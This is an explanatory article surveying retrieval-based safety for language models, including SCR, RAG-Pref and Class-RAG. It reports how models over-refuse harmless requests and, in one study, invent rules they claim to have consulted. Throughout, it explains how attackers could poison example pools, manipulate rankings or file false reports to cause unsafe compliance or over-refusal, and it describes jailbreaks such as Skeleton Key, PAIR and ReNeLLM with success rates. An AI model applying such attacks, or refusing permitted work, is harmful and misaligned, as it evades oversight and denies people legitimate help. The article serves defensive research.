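# Attacks on language models whose safety depends on retrieved examples

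## How a model's safety can come to depend on retrieved examples

A language model is a program that predicts the next words in a text. Developers usually make a model safe through safety training, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine how it computes) until it tends to refuse harmful requests. Some systems supplement or replace this training by looking up a few stored examples for each query, such as past requests and the refusals that followed, and placing them before the query for the model to imitate. Each example is called a demonstration, the stored collection is the example pool, and the method is retrieval-conditioned alignment. Anyone who can add to the pool or influence what the lookup returns can change how the model behaves without changing its weights.

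### Learning from examples in the input

Safety that depends on retrieved examples relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave models a dozen short sentences, each followed by an invented label, "foo" for pleasant remarks and "bar" for complaints. When shown a new complaint, the model answers "bar" without any change to its weights.

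Gao and Gao also traced the mechanism in three models of three to four billion parameters. Each label's position stores both the label and the class of the sentence before it. At the end of the input, about ninety attention heads (components that move information between positions) compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the labels that match. They studied only two-way labelling, and a refusal is longer and more complex than a label such as "foo". Still, the mechanism suggests that a planted example with the right sort of request and the wrong response is dangerous because the model matches on the request and copies the response.

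In-context learning can even stand in for training. In *In-Context Alignment*, Han (2023) used a version of Meta's Llama-2 that had not been trained to follow instructions and retrieved about nine demonstrations per query from a pool of 9,716. Without demonstrations, the 13-billion-parameter model beat an older OpenAI model in 11.4% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. It won 62.9% with random demonstrations and 78.4% with retrieved ones, so most of the gain came from having any examples, and 15.5 points came from having relevant ones.

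The model was less reliable on safety. When Han asked it to insult the user with swear words, it sometimes refused and sometimes swore, even though no attacker was involved. Of the five best-matching demonstrations, two paired a dubious request with a refusal and three paired an inoffensive request with an ordinary answer. Han guessed that this mix caused the inconsistent behaviour and that a larger, finer-grained pool might fix it.

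### Safety in weights and safety in fetched text

In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) use two formulas to contrast training-time and inference-time alignment. Training-time alignment gives the model M new parameters θ′, so its answer to a query x is y = M(x; θ′). Inference-time alignment changes the input instead of the parameters, so the answer becomes y = M(R ⊕ x), where R is text placed before the query and ⊕ denotes concatenation. R is a risk report from a separate guard in their system, and a handful of demonstrations in retrieval-conditioned alignment.

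The reasons to rely on retrieved examples for safety are mostly cost and speed. Retraining is expensive, and a customer who reaches a model only through a provider's interface cannot retrain it. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *Membrane* that safety held in fixed parameters is hard to revise after release, whereas an external pool can grow without retraining. But the pool is also vulnerable because it is designed for people and programs to write to, while outsiders have no ordinary way to change a model's weights. If the model also has safety training, text planted in the pool still has to overcome that training.

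### Embeddings, cosine similarity and top-k

The method comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches stored text relevant to a query and gives both to the model, usually to supply facts. The retriever, which fetches the text, scores how similar two texts are. To make this possible, an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) reports that web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 numbers per text, and that the largest research embeddings have around 4,096.

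A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings pictured as arrows from a common origin:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies the arrows' lengths. Arrows pointing the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and arrows pointing in opposite directions score −1. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.8, and doubling the length of either arrow doesn't change the score.

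In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) write retrieval as R(q, D) = Top_k {σ(E(q), E(D_i))}. The encoder E embeds the query q and every stored item D_i, the function σ scores each pair, and the retriever returns the k items with the highest scores. Only these items reach the model, so an item ranked k + 1 has no effect on its response to that query.

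Even without an attacker, the retriever cannot return every combination of examples. Weller and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions in the embedding limits how many different top-k sets queries can retrieve. To make every set of 100 items out of a million retrievable, with a modest score gap between the chosen items and the rest, an embedding needs at least 425 dimensions, and considerably more in practice.

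### One query, six stages

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's email account, and the chatbot draws on a pool of past requests and responses. Its answer depends on how examples are written to the pool, indexed, ranked, selected, and ordered, and on how the model reads the result. An attacker can act at any of these six stages.

The attacker adds an entry to the example store before the query is made. The entry might be a near-copy of the expected request with a helpful answer attached. Tran and colleagues describe the realistic attacker as insert-only, able to add items but not to read or delete the others.

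The system also indexes items in advance, splitting long ones into pieces and computing an embedding for each piece. Han indexed only the request half of each demonstration, so the response had no effect on the score. An attacker facing such a design could copy a likely request word for word and attach any response. Choi and colleagues embed the whole entry, including its conditions for blocking and for allowing, which ties the score more closely to the content. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing poisoned texts become much less effective after splitting and reranking, although it also presents an attack built to survive both. A demonstration of a few sentences may well fit in one piece and so avoid being split.

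When a query arrives, the retriever scores the items, and many systems then pass the highest-scoring ones to a reranker, a second model that examines them more closely and reorders them. The retriever compares embeddings computed separately for the query and each item, whereas the reranker processes the query and item together. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) credits this joint processing with lowering the rank of passages into which an attacker has pasted the target question, because the pasted question clashes with the text around it. It is doubtful that this helps much with demonstrations. An honest demonstration should also open with a request like the user's, so a copied request does not clash with the rest of the demonstration.

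Selection keeps the k top-ranked entries, often with extra rules. Han skipped demonstrations longer than 500 tokens (word pieces) and stopped before the total passed 3,000. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) has guard agents that look up similar past cases using both a similarity threshold and a fixed number of top matches. Choi and colleagues have a language model discard retrieved entries that do not apply. Places are limited under any of these rules, so an attacker who can only insert entries can do something close to deleting them. An inserted entry that outscores a refusal displaces it from the model's input, though the refusal stays in the pool.

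The order of demonstrations can also matter. Han put the most relevant one last, next to the query. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites earlier work in which reordering the same demonstrations raised or lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by about 15%. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) placed a mix of harmless and harmful requests, all answered helpfully, before a new harmful query. They found that harmful demonstrations had the most effect when they were nearest the query. This isn't a general rule of in-context learning, since Gao and Gao found heads that work against the most recently seen label. But in a system laid out like Han's, a high relevance score could get a demonstration both selected and put in the most influential position.

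A model's safety training affects how it responds to the examples it reads. Dai and Patel tested models with up to 128 demonstrations. Compliance with harmful queries generally rose with the share of harmful demonstrations in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, but stayed low throughout in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. An example can also do damage without having a wrong answer. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) changed only the input text of stored examples, by swapping synonyms or characters or adding a few tokens, and left every label unchanged. GPT-4's accuracy on the tasks fell by 10%.

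*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes a defence that uses the same sensitivity. It appends one fixed safety demonstration to the input, which substantially lowered the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. Because the system does not retrieve this demonstration, an attacker cannot displace it by planting an entry that ranks higher.

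### A small example with invented numbers

The table lists a pool of five entries and a sixth that an attacker inserts. The scores are made-up values for each entry's similarity to the query about the neighbour's email account, and k = 2.

| Entry | Stored request | Stored response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read a partner's private messages | Refusal | 0.84 |
| B | Log in to a colleague's work account | Refusal | 0.79 |
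| C | Recover one's own forgotten password | Helpful answer | 0.72 |
| D | Write a polite email to a neighbour | Helpful answer | 0.55 |
| E | Cook a lentil soup | Helpful answer | 0.10 |
| F (inserted) | Open a neighbour's mailbox unnoticed | Helpful answer | 0.91 |

Before the insertion, the model receives two refusals, A and B. Afterwards it receives F, an example of complying, and A. B is still in the pool, unchanged, but no longer affects this query. The model now sees a mixture like the one in Han's swearing test. If the system places the best match last, F sits next to the query.

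Any entry scoring above 0.79 would have displaced B. Displacing A as well would take two inserted entries scoring above 0.84. A large pool does not by itself prevent this. Adding a million soup recipes would leave the top two unchanged, but adding two more refusals that score above 0.91 would push F out. The hard part for the attacker is guessing how users will word the request.

### Poisoning, ranking manipulation and prompt injection

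Entry F is a case of corpus poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters stored items so that the system retrieves them and they change its output. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) formally defines this as changing the stored collection D to D′ = D ∪ D_poi while leaving the retriever and the model untouched. According to *ShieldRAG* (2026), the attack succeeds only if the planted text gets into the top k results and then moves the model to the attacker's answer. PoisonedRAG, an attack from 2024, builds each passage from one segment that gets it retrieved and another that influences the model. A demonstration already has both parts, since its request gets it retrieved and its response influences the output.

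Ranking manipulation means making an item score higher than its relevance or quality deserves. Web spammers did this to PageRank, the link-based score behind Google's early results, without access to Google's machines. Ranking manipulation is usually part of a poisoning attack, but it can do harm even when the content is true. For example, if someone raised entry C's score from 0.72 to 0.80, a genuine answer about recovering one's own password would displace a refusal.

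Prompt injection hides instructions in data, such as an order to ignore earlier rules in a document that the system will retrieve. A poisoned demonstration shows a request and a response without giving the model any orders, so a filter that looks for commands in retrieved text would find none. Defences are often specific to one kind of attack. *RAGuard* (2026) defends against planted falsehoods and excludes instruction injection, floods of irrelevant passages and hidden triggers from its scope.

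### Who can write to a pool

*DenialRAG* (2026) describes a typical setup in which the deployer controls the retriever, the model and the standing instructions, but the stored content may come from editors, indexers, third parties and internal contributors. The examples in a safety pool could come from operator staff, users, outside data suppliers or the open web.

Staff have the most direct access to the pool of retrieved examples. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes that fixed collections have known sources and limited write access, so an attacker would need to be an insider or to have taken over an insider's account. Data suppliers can affect the pool earlier, when it is first filled. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) initially fill their pool from an outside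 dataset. Whoever assembles such a dataset in effect supplies examples to every pool built on it.

Users can add to a system's stored examples indirectly. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) builds the memory of a guardrail, a separate check that allows or refuses requests, from mistakes that users report. The system stayed robust with 20% of the reported labels flipped. Such flips are a fair model of careless users, but an attacker would aim false reports at one topic. Some systems also store conversations, in which case an attacker may not need a report form. Tran and colleagues describe MINJA, an attack that planted malicious records in an agent's memory through queries alone.

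If a system indexes public pages, attackers can plant text in it through the open web. *InceptionRAG* (2026) points to Wikipedia edits and forum posts as ways in, and *EmoRAG* (2025) cites a conservative estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Such figures are of little use for judging a curated collection of refusals, which the public can't freely edit. *ToxicRAG* (2026) assumes an attacker who can append one document per target question, and treats whether any real deployment allows this as a separate question. For safety pools, the user route seems the most plausible for an outsider, because the appeal of these pools is that they learn from reports and conversations. To trace a bad entry afterwards, an operator needs a record of its provenance, meaning who wrote it, when, and how it entered the pool.

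### Unsafe compliance and over-refusal

An attacker may want the model to help with a request it should refuse, or to refuse a harmless one (over-refusal). Kim and colleagues note that when AI agents handle private data and run tools, a wrong permission can leak secrets or authorise a dangerous action, and a wrong refusal blocks legitimate work. In the invented pool, an entry pairing the request in C with a refusal would make the model more likely to refuse people locked out of their own accounts.

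Over-refusal gets less attention as a goal of attack, though it may be easier to achieve. Guards already over-refuse without being attacked. Choi and colleagues tested several on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful agent tasks with harmless counterparts. Guards with fixed knowledge refused 73–85% of the harmless tasks, earlier guards with growing memories refused 28–53%, and *Membrane*, which stores the conditions for allowing a request alongside those for blocking it, refused 7–14%. An attacker trying to increase refusals would often be worsening an existing fault, and an operator could easily mistake the result for caution. Kim and colleagues let operators set separate evidence thresholds for stored rules that allow requests and stored rules that refuse them. An operator worried about leaks would sensibly demand more evidence for rules that allow requests, which leaves rules that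 refuse them easier to plant.

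## Safety Context Retrieval and other systems that align a model with fetched examples

One line describes Han's 2023 experiment, the plainest version of retrieval-conditioned alignment:

r ~ π_θ(R(p; D), p)

The user's prompt is p, the example pool is D, and R(p; D) is the handful of demonstrations that the retriever picks from D for p. The response r is sampled from the model π, whose weights θ do not change. Han used a Llama-2 model with no safety training, so any good behaviour beyond what the model already had must have come from the retrieved text.

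With retrieved examples, this model's win rate was 78.4%, which compares well with those of trained models. Guanaco, an earlier Llama of the same size that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on about 9,000 examples, won 76.9%. Meta's chat version of Llama-2, which Han estimates was trained on three million examples, won 84.1%. The method needs a capable model with room for a long input. The first-generation Llama, which had space for about three demonstrations, won only 36.7%.

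Han took the pool's prompts from an open-source collection and had ChatGPT write the responses, so the refusals in the pool came from ChatGPT's safety training and served as examples for another model to copy. In Han's swearing test, the examples mixed ordinary answers with two refusals, one to a request for a dirty joke and the other to a request for help putting a curse on somebody. A 70-billion-parameter version of the model also refused on some tries and swore on others, with cruder insults, although it won 88.5% of comparisons overall. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that using a larger model does not by itself resolve a conflict among the examples.

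Earlier the same year, Meade, Gella and colleagues had tried the idea on toxic conversation in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (2023). Their pool held 42,000 conversations in which one person says something unsafe and the other replies constructively. The more of these they added to a model's prompt, the more often it replied safely, and conversations similar to the current one generally helped more than random ones. When human judges compared a 30-billion-parameter model's replies with and without ten retrieved conversations, they found the replies with them more prosocial in 71% of comparisons and the replies without them more prosocial in 9%. The replies also became less varied. Unlike some later researchers, Meade and colleagues found that the order of the conversations in the prompt made no difference.

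### Fixed refusals as a defence

A simpler approach skips retrieval and shows the model the same refusals with every query. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) called this in-context defence in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. They placed one or two harmful requests, each with a refusal, before the user's query and tested this defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's safety training.

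One jailbreak adds a computed string of odd characters to the request. One example refusal cut its success rate on Vicuna, an open chat model, from 60% to 12%, and two cut it to 4%. Another jailbreak, PAIR, has a second model rewrite the request until it works. Two example refusals cut PAIR's success rate from 26% to 2% on Llama-2 but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna. When Wei and colleagues let the attacker compute the string with the example refusals already in place, average success fell from 65% to 40%. The defence added at most about 2% to the running time.

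They also offered a theory of why so few examples are enough. Suppose that the model's responses are a mixture of a harmful distribution P_H and a safe one P_S:

P = λ P_H + (1 − λ) P_S

Safety training makes λ small, but not zero. Each refusal in the input is evidence that the conversation comes from the safe distribution. If a refusal is at least e^Δ times as likely under P_S as under P_H, then k refusals multiply the odds of the safe distribution by at least e^(kΔ). To bring the model's risk within ε of the safe distribution's, it is enough to have

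k ≥ (1/Δ) [ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)]

The same formula applies to an attacker who uses harmful demonstrations, with ln(1/λ) in place of ln(1/(1 − λ)). With made-up values of λ = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and Δ = 1, the defender needs four demonstrations and the attacker needs nine. Safety training gives the defender this advantage, which would presumably be smaller or absent in a model like Han's, which had no safety training. But the theory counts every refusal as equally good evidence, however relevant it is, whereas Meade and colleagues found that similar examples improved safety more than random ones.

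Refusal demonstrations also become less effective when the attacker supplies many harmful ones. When the user's prompt contained ten harmful demonstrations, two refusals reduced the attack success rate on Vicuna only from 87% to 56%. Wei and colleagues suggested putting the refusals after the attacker's text instead, and *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* places its single example there.

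Demonstrations mainly affect the start of a response, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*. They compared a model's word probabilities with and without demonstrations and found that the differences faded after the first few words. Their method drops the demonstrations after ten tokens, keeping some of the model's internal state, and still produces good responses. Because the opening words of a response often determine whether it is a refusal, a fetched example, whether legitimate or planted, may need to influence only those words.

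### How Safety Context Retrieval works

Chen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on in-context defence, started with a jailbreak that fixed example refusals did little to stop. In Skeleton Key, the user persuades the model to revise its rules so that it answers everything and merely adds a warning. The jailbreak succeeded 53.4% of the time on average against three undefended models, and 40.6% of the time against fixed example refusals. When the examples showed refusals of a different jailbreak, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key still succeeded 42.5% of the time. Because examples of resisting one jailbreak helped little against another, they wanted a system that would fetch examples matching the jailbreak being used.

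Safety Context Retrieval (SCR) starts with a pool of 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests and their refusals, which Chen and colleagues sampled from the WildJailbreak research dataset.

The pool grows when somebody identifies a new jailbreak, a. The system samples some harmful requests p_j and disguises each with the jailbreak to get a(p_j). It then sends the undisguised request to a well-protected model, F_S, and stores the pair [a(p_j), F_S(p_j)], which matches the disguised request with the refusal of the plain one. Because F_S receives only the undisguised request, it never has to withstand the new jailbreak. Chen and colleagues say that tens of examples per jailbreak are enough, with minimal human auditing.

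The retriever embeds each query and finds the four most similar stored requests. The system places these requests and their refusals under a short instruction to behave safely and ethically, adds the query, and passes everything to the model.

Chen and colleagues tested SCR on three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Jailbreak | How it works | No defence | Fixed refusals | SCR | SCR on Llama / Qwen / Mistral |
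|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG-T | Adds a string computed on another model | 34.9 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 / 1.8 / 5.2 |
| In-context attack | Puts 50 harmful demonstrations first | 45.4 | 20.3 | 7.4 | 0.5 / 14.0 / 7.8 |
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request | 33.3 | 21.5 | 15.9 | 9.8 / 19.2 / 18.8 |
| TAP | Explores a tree of rewrites | 29.8 | 17.9 | 10.1 | 3.0 / 11.5 / 15.8 |
| Translation | Puts the request into Marathi | 13.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
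| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to revise its rules | 53.4 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 10.2 / 32.6 / 18.4 |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a writing or coding task | 58.3 | 20.3 | 9.7 | 0.0 / 15.0 / 14.0 |

SCR had the lowest average in every row, but the translation, Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM rows measure how well a patch works once the defender knows the attack. Although Chen and colleagues present these as new attacks "in the wild", they put 100 examples of each into the pool before testing, while the fixed refusals got no such help. The GCG-T, PAIR and TAP rows are a better guide to attacks for which the pool has no tailored examples. In those rows, the gains over fixed refusals are smaller, between 5.6 and 7.8 points.

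Retrieved examples gave Qwen little protection against Skeleton Key. The attack succeeded 42.9% of the time with no defence, 43.9% with three retrieved examples and 32.6% with four. ReNeLLM's success rate on Qwen is 15% in the main comparison but 21% in a separate test with four examples, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

The system is slower than fixed refusals. A multiple-choice benchmark took 81.4 seconds with four examples and 48.9 seconds without them. Memory use roughly doubled because the retriever is a seven-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues consider the overhead manageable, and a smaller retriever would presumably reduce it.

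Average performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Scores fell from 70.3% to 69.1% on school mathematics and stayed at 63.3% on the multiple-choice test. On a programming benchmark, Llama lost 4.3 points and Qwen gained 11.6. Four example refusals are unlikely to make a model better at programming, so that benchmark is probably noisy or sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

None of these tests includes requests near the border between harmful and harmless, where over-refusal would show up. SCR seems at risk of over-refusal because every entry in the pool is a refusal, and it fetches four of them even for a question about soup. The entries made for new jailbreaks look riskier. ReNeLLM hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking task, so one stored example pairs a request to improve a LaTeX table with a refusal. A user with a harmless table to improve might well retrieve several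 such refusals, but Chen and colleagues report no test of this.

### Eight to sixteen entries among 50,000

Before building the full system, Chen and colleagues tested whether a retriever could find a few relevant examples in a large pool. They added varying numbers of examples made for one jailbreak to pools of 500 to 50,000 others, then checked whether the top four results for a query using that jailbreak were also made for it. For Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, accuracy approached 100% once the pool held 8 to 16 such examples, even among 50,000 others. Accuracy was lower for the translation jailbreak, which they attributed to multilingual requests already in the pool.

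This is very good for a defender, because a person could write or check sixteen entries, about 0.03% of the pool, in an afternoon.

SCR's retrieval may work equally well for an attacker. This is an inference, since Chen and colleagues added only refusals and measured only whether the retriever found them. But SCR's retriever, like Han's, scores only the stored requests, so if 8 to 16 refusals of requests in an unusual style reliably come up for queries in that style, 8 to 16 compliant answers to such requests should too. Because SCR retrieves four examples, four malicious entries could be enough if they outrank everything else.

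The inference is strongest when the attacker also writes the query. Such an attacker can invent a phrasing that nobody else uses, plant entries in it, and later send a harmful request in the same phrasing, with hardly any competition from legitimate entries. The inference is weaker when the attacker wants to change the responses that strangers receive, because their requests will use common wording and many legitimate entries in a pool of 50,000 refusals will be close to them. The lower accuracy for translation supports this, since the added entries in that case had to compete with existing neighbours.

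SCR's update procedure also makes it hard to insert a compliant answer through a false jailbreak report, which would otherwise be the easiest attack. The person reporting a jailbreak supplies the wording that disguises a harmful request, but F_S writes the response. To insert a compliant answer, an attacker would have to corrupt the source dataset, the protected model or the stored pool. A false report could more plausibly insert refusals. If someone reported a common, harmless phrasing as a jailbreak, the system would attach refusals to it, and people who use that phrasing would have harmless requests refused.

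The instruction above the retrieved entries introduces them as examples of what the model should not do, but then labels each one a safe example. The meaning is clear enough when the entries are refusals. A planted compliant answer would appear under the same heading, and it is unclear whether the model would copy it or avoid it.

The paper's appendix on limitations lists gaps in the pool's coverage of new attacks, poor matches for complex or ambiguous prompts, the need for some human oversight of additions, and the extra computation. The stated reason for oversight is that automatically written refusals may be of poor quality, not that someone may have tampered with them. The appendix does not mention a poisoned pool, which is a little surprising because the paper's review of earlier work cites research on poisoned RAG collections.

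### RAG-Pref and requests that look innocent

An AI agent that can use tools faces harmful requests that contain no suspicious words. *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025) calls these falsely benign attacks. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. In earlier work that Halloran cites, Llama-3 models refused requests for remote access to a computer when the requests included words such as "hack" or "backdoor", but carried out the same requests without those words.

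Halloran also showed how such a request could reach an agent through retrieval. The attacker puts the request at the bottom of a web page, in this case a chili recipe, and a user asks the agent to save the page in a searchable database. When the user later asks about a topic the attacker chose, the agent retrieves the hidden request and carries it out. Two attacks of this kind worked against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

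The proposed defence, RAG-Pref, keeps two pools, one of preferred examples and one of dispreferred examples. For each query the system does the following:

1. It computes an embedding of the query.
2. It fetches the k closest items from the preferred pool.
3. It fetches the k closest items from the dispreferred pool.
4. It instructs the model to follow the preferred items and avoid the dispreferred ones, and generates a response.

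*Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026), a revised version, gives the fullest results. Halloran began with about 34,000 public reports of software vulnerabilities and used GPT-4o to turn the feasible ones into 1,150 friendly-sounding requests. For each request, the preferred response is a refusal, and the dispreferred response is the series of tool calls that would carry out the attack. The pools also contain harmless requests, with correct tool calls preferred and wrong ones dispreferred. Halloran kept 115 attacks for testing.

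The table shows the percentage of test attacks refused, averaged over ten tries each. DPO and SafeDPO are training methods, applied here to the same pairs of examples.

| Model | Original | DPO | SafeDPO | RAG-Pref alone | RAG-Pref and SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 45 | 47 | 63 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 43 | 45 | 95 | 97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 31 | 40 | 28 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14 | 15 | 13 | 59 | 59 |
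| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16 | 18 | 19 | 64 | 64 |

Retrieval worked better than training on every model except the smallest, which did best with both. The test attacks came from the same process as the stored ones, so the retriever could probably find close matches, and attacks from another source would be a harder test.

Averages over ten tries also overstate safety when an attacker can ask again. The 2025 version has a stricter measure that counts an attack as refused only if the model refuses all ten times. On a slightly different set of models, the average refusal rate by this measure was 6.7% with DPO, 12.2% with RAG-Pref and 24.1% with both. The stricter measure seems more relevant for an agent that could give away a password on one bad try.

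Ordinary RAG, with a single pool, lowered refusals in two of the models. Halloran's explanation is that a model shown attacks without any contrast may take them as behaviour to copy, and offers a theorem in support of using both pools. Let X be the query, Y the response, Z_w the preferred examples and Z_l the dispreferred ones. Then

I(Y; Z_w, Z_l | X) = I(Y; Z_w | X) + I(Y; Z_l | X, Z_w)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Halloran calls the last term contrastive information and proves it positive, on the assumption that the dispreferred examples influence the model at all. The difficulty is that the term measures how much the examples change the response, and not whether the change is for the better. Poisoned examples would satisfy the theorem just as well. On two general chat benchmarks Halloran estimated the term at between 0.07% and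 0.68% of the total. The refusal rates are much better evidence for RAG-Pref than the theorem is.

With two pools, an attacker who can alter labels could also move the tool calls for an attack into the preferred pool without writing any new text. Halloran leaves to future work the question of robustness to adaptive attacks, in which the person making the requests knows the stored examples. Learning them would not be hard, since the dataset is public.

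### Fetching rules, cases and scenarios

Some systems fetch rules instead of worked examples. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a document of 107 safety rules in 21 categories and let the model decide when to consult it. For Qwen3-8B without further training, this raised the average safety score from 68.9% to 96.6%, but over-refusal rose from 5.1% to 22.7%. On the hardest set of borderline requests, over-refusal rose from 15.1% to 71.7%. When Wang and colleagues instead fetched rules for every query, models tended to match harmless requests to prohibitions that did not apply. These results make the lack of an over-refusal test for SCR more concerning.

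Training the model to use the rules lowered over-refusal to 4.3% and raised safety to 99.0%. This loses part of the appeal of a training-free method, although an operator could still edit the rules afterwards. A list of 107 rules is also short enough for staff to write and guard, unlike a pool that grows from user reports. However, a model that chooses when to consult its rules can fail in other ways. Before training, the models sometimes invented rules and wrote as if they had looked them up.

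Other researchers borrow from case law. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) retrieves past decisions, selects those that apply and uses them as precedents in place of abstract guidelines. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a set of cases can give more specific guidance than an abstract principle, which depends on the model's understanding of it and is hard to predict in new situations. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) instead uses cases to train the model, which reduced both harmful responses and over-refusal. Editing the stored cases after training would not affect such a model.

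*Spica* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) addresses disagreement about values. Its pool contains scenarios, each with possible responses and individual people's ratings of those responses. For a given group of users, the retriever considers similarity but also favours scenarios on which members of the group agree with one another and scenarios on which individual members rate some responses much higher than others. The gains were modest, at 0.053 points on a five-point scale overall and 0.16 for traditionally disadvantaged groups. The design also allows ranking manipulation, because coordinated accounts that gave the same extreme ratings would raise a scenario's score on both counts without adding text to the pool.

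*Membrane*, the system of Choi and colleagues, updates its safety memory as it runs. After each interaction, a language model decides whether to create, update or delete an entry, or do nothing. It is instructed to choose by how well the retrieved entries already cover the case, and to delete an entry that misled the guard. The model also sees a verdict on whether the guard was right, but is instructed not to let the verdict drive the choice. In the experiments the verdict came from the known labels of the test queries, and a deployed system would need another source. If users supplied the verdict, false feedback might still make a good entry look as if it had misled the guard.

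Kim and colleagues argue that weak evidence is more dangerous in a safety memory than in an ordinary one, so their system reuses a broad rule only if a cautious lower estimate of its reliability is high enough. On one standard calculation, three confirmations with no failures give a lower estimate of about 0.47, and thirty give about 0.91. Such a scheme would therefore give little weight to a single false report but considerable weight to thirty coordinated ones.

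### The case for fetching examples

The designers mainly argue that retrieval is faster than training. Developers find new jailbreaks after release, and Meade and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that correcting each one by training requires more data and another training run. Xu and colleagues likewise doubt that training can keep up with new attacks. In Halloran's measurements, training a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO took 13.3 hours, while preparing the RAG-Pref pools took about six seconds. Answering the test queries then took longer with retrieval, 1.8 hours instead of 1.4, but the short preparation time matters more to a defender in the middle of an attack.

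Repeated training has other drawbacks. Chen and colleagues compare SCR with Rapid Response, which fine-tunes on a few samples of each new attack, and argue that frequent fine-tuning can make a model lose earlier abilities. Fine-tuning also has to be repeated for every model, while several models can share one pool of examples. Han adds that fetched examples let an operator load the same weights on every server and still align the model differently for different users, even within one batch of queries. This flexibility could matter more than the savings when values change over time or differ between groups.

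The argument from transparency is the most interesting one for security. Han could look at five retrieved prompts and plausibly guess within minutes why the model swore at a user, which nobody can do by reading a model's weights. A record of the retrieved prompts would also help an operator investigate a suspected attack, because a planted entry works only if it appears among the active examples.

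That advantage applies mostly after something has gone wrong, when there are only four examples to read. Reading 50,000 in advance is much harder, and an entry's wording does not always show how it will affect a model. SCR can also be updated quickly against a new jailbreak because its additions need so little human auditing, and checking every entry and its origin would sacrifice some of that speed.

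## Class-RAG and safety classifiers that consult a library of labelled examples

The systems described so far give retrieved examples to the model that answers the user. Other systems give them to a safety classifier, a separate model that labels requests safe or unsafe. Each example is a past text with its label, and researchers usually call the collection a library. A corrupted entry can make the classifier let a harmful request through or block a harmless one, but it cannot make the classifier write anything harmful.

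Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) built such a classifier at Meta and described it in *Class-RAG*. As with other retrieval systems, the main reason was to make updates faster. They report that a new library entry takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining typically takes several days to weeks.

### How Class-RAG reaches a verdict

Class-RAG consists of an embedding model, a library, a retriever and a classifier. Each library entry holds a prompt, its label, its embedding and a short explanation of the label. To build the library, Chen, Shen and colleagues took 61,128 labelled prompts from a dataset called CoPro, grouped similar ones and kept the most central prompt of each group. This left 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe entries. The language model Llama-3-70B wrote the explanations.

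When a prompt x arrives, the system embeds it and measures its distance to the stored prompts:

d(a, b) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

If all the stored embeddings have the same length, the smallest distance corresponds to the highest cosine similarity. The retriever returns the two nearest unsafe entries, u₁ and u₂, and the two nearest safe ones, s₁ and s₂. The classifier, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, reads all four with their explanations and gives a score:

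score(x) = P("unsafe" | u₁, u₂, s₁, s₂, x)

The classifier also learned during training to cite the examples behind its verdict and explain its reasoning. In use, it stops after the first word to save time, so an operator can see the four examples but not how they affected the verdict.

Because Class-RAG always retrieves two safe and two unsafe examples, a planted entry falsely labelled "safe" can displace only another safe entry. The drawback is that the classifier sees two unsafe examples even when the prompt is harmless. In one example from the paper, a garbled description of a clock tower comes with unsafe entries about old men and safe entries about a dancer and a giggling child.

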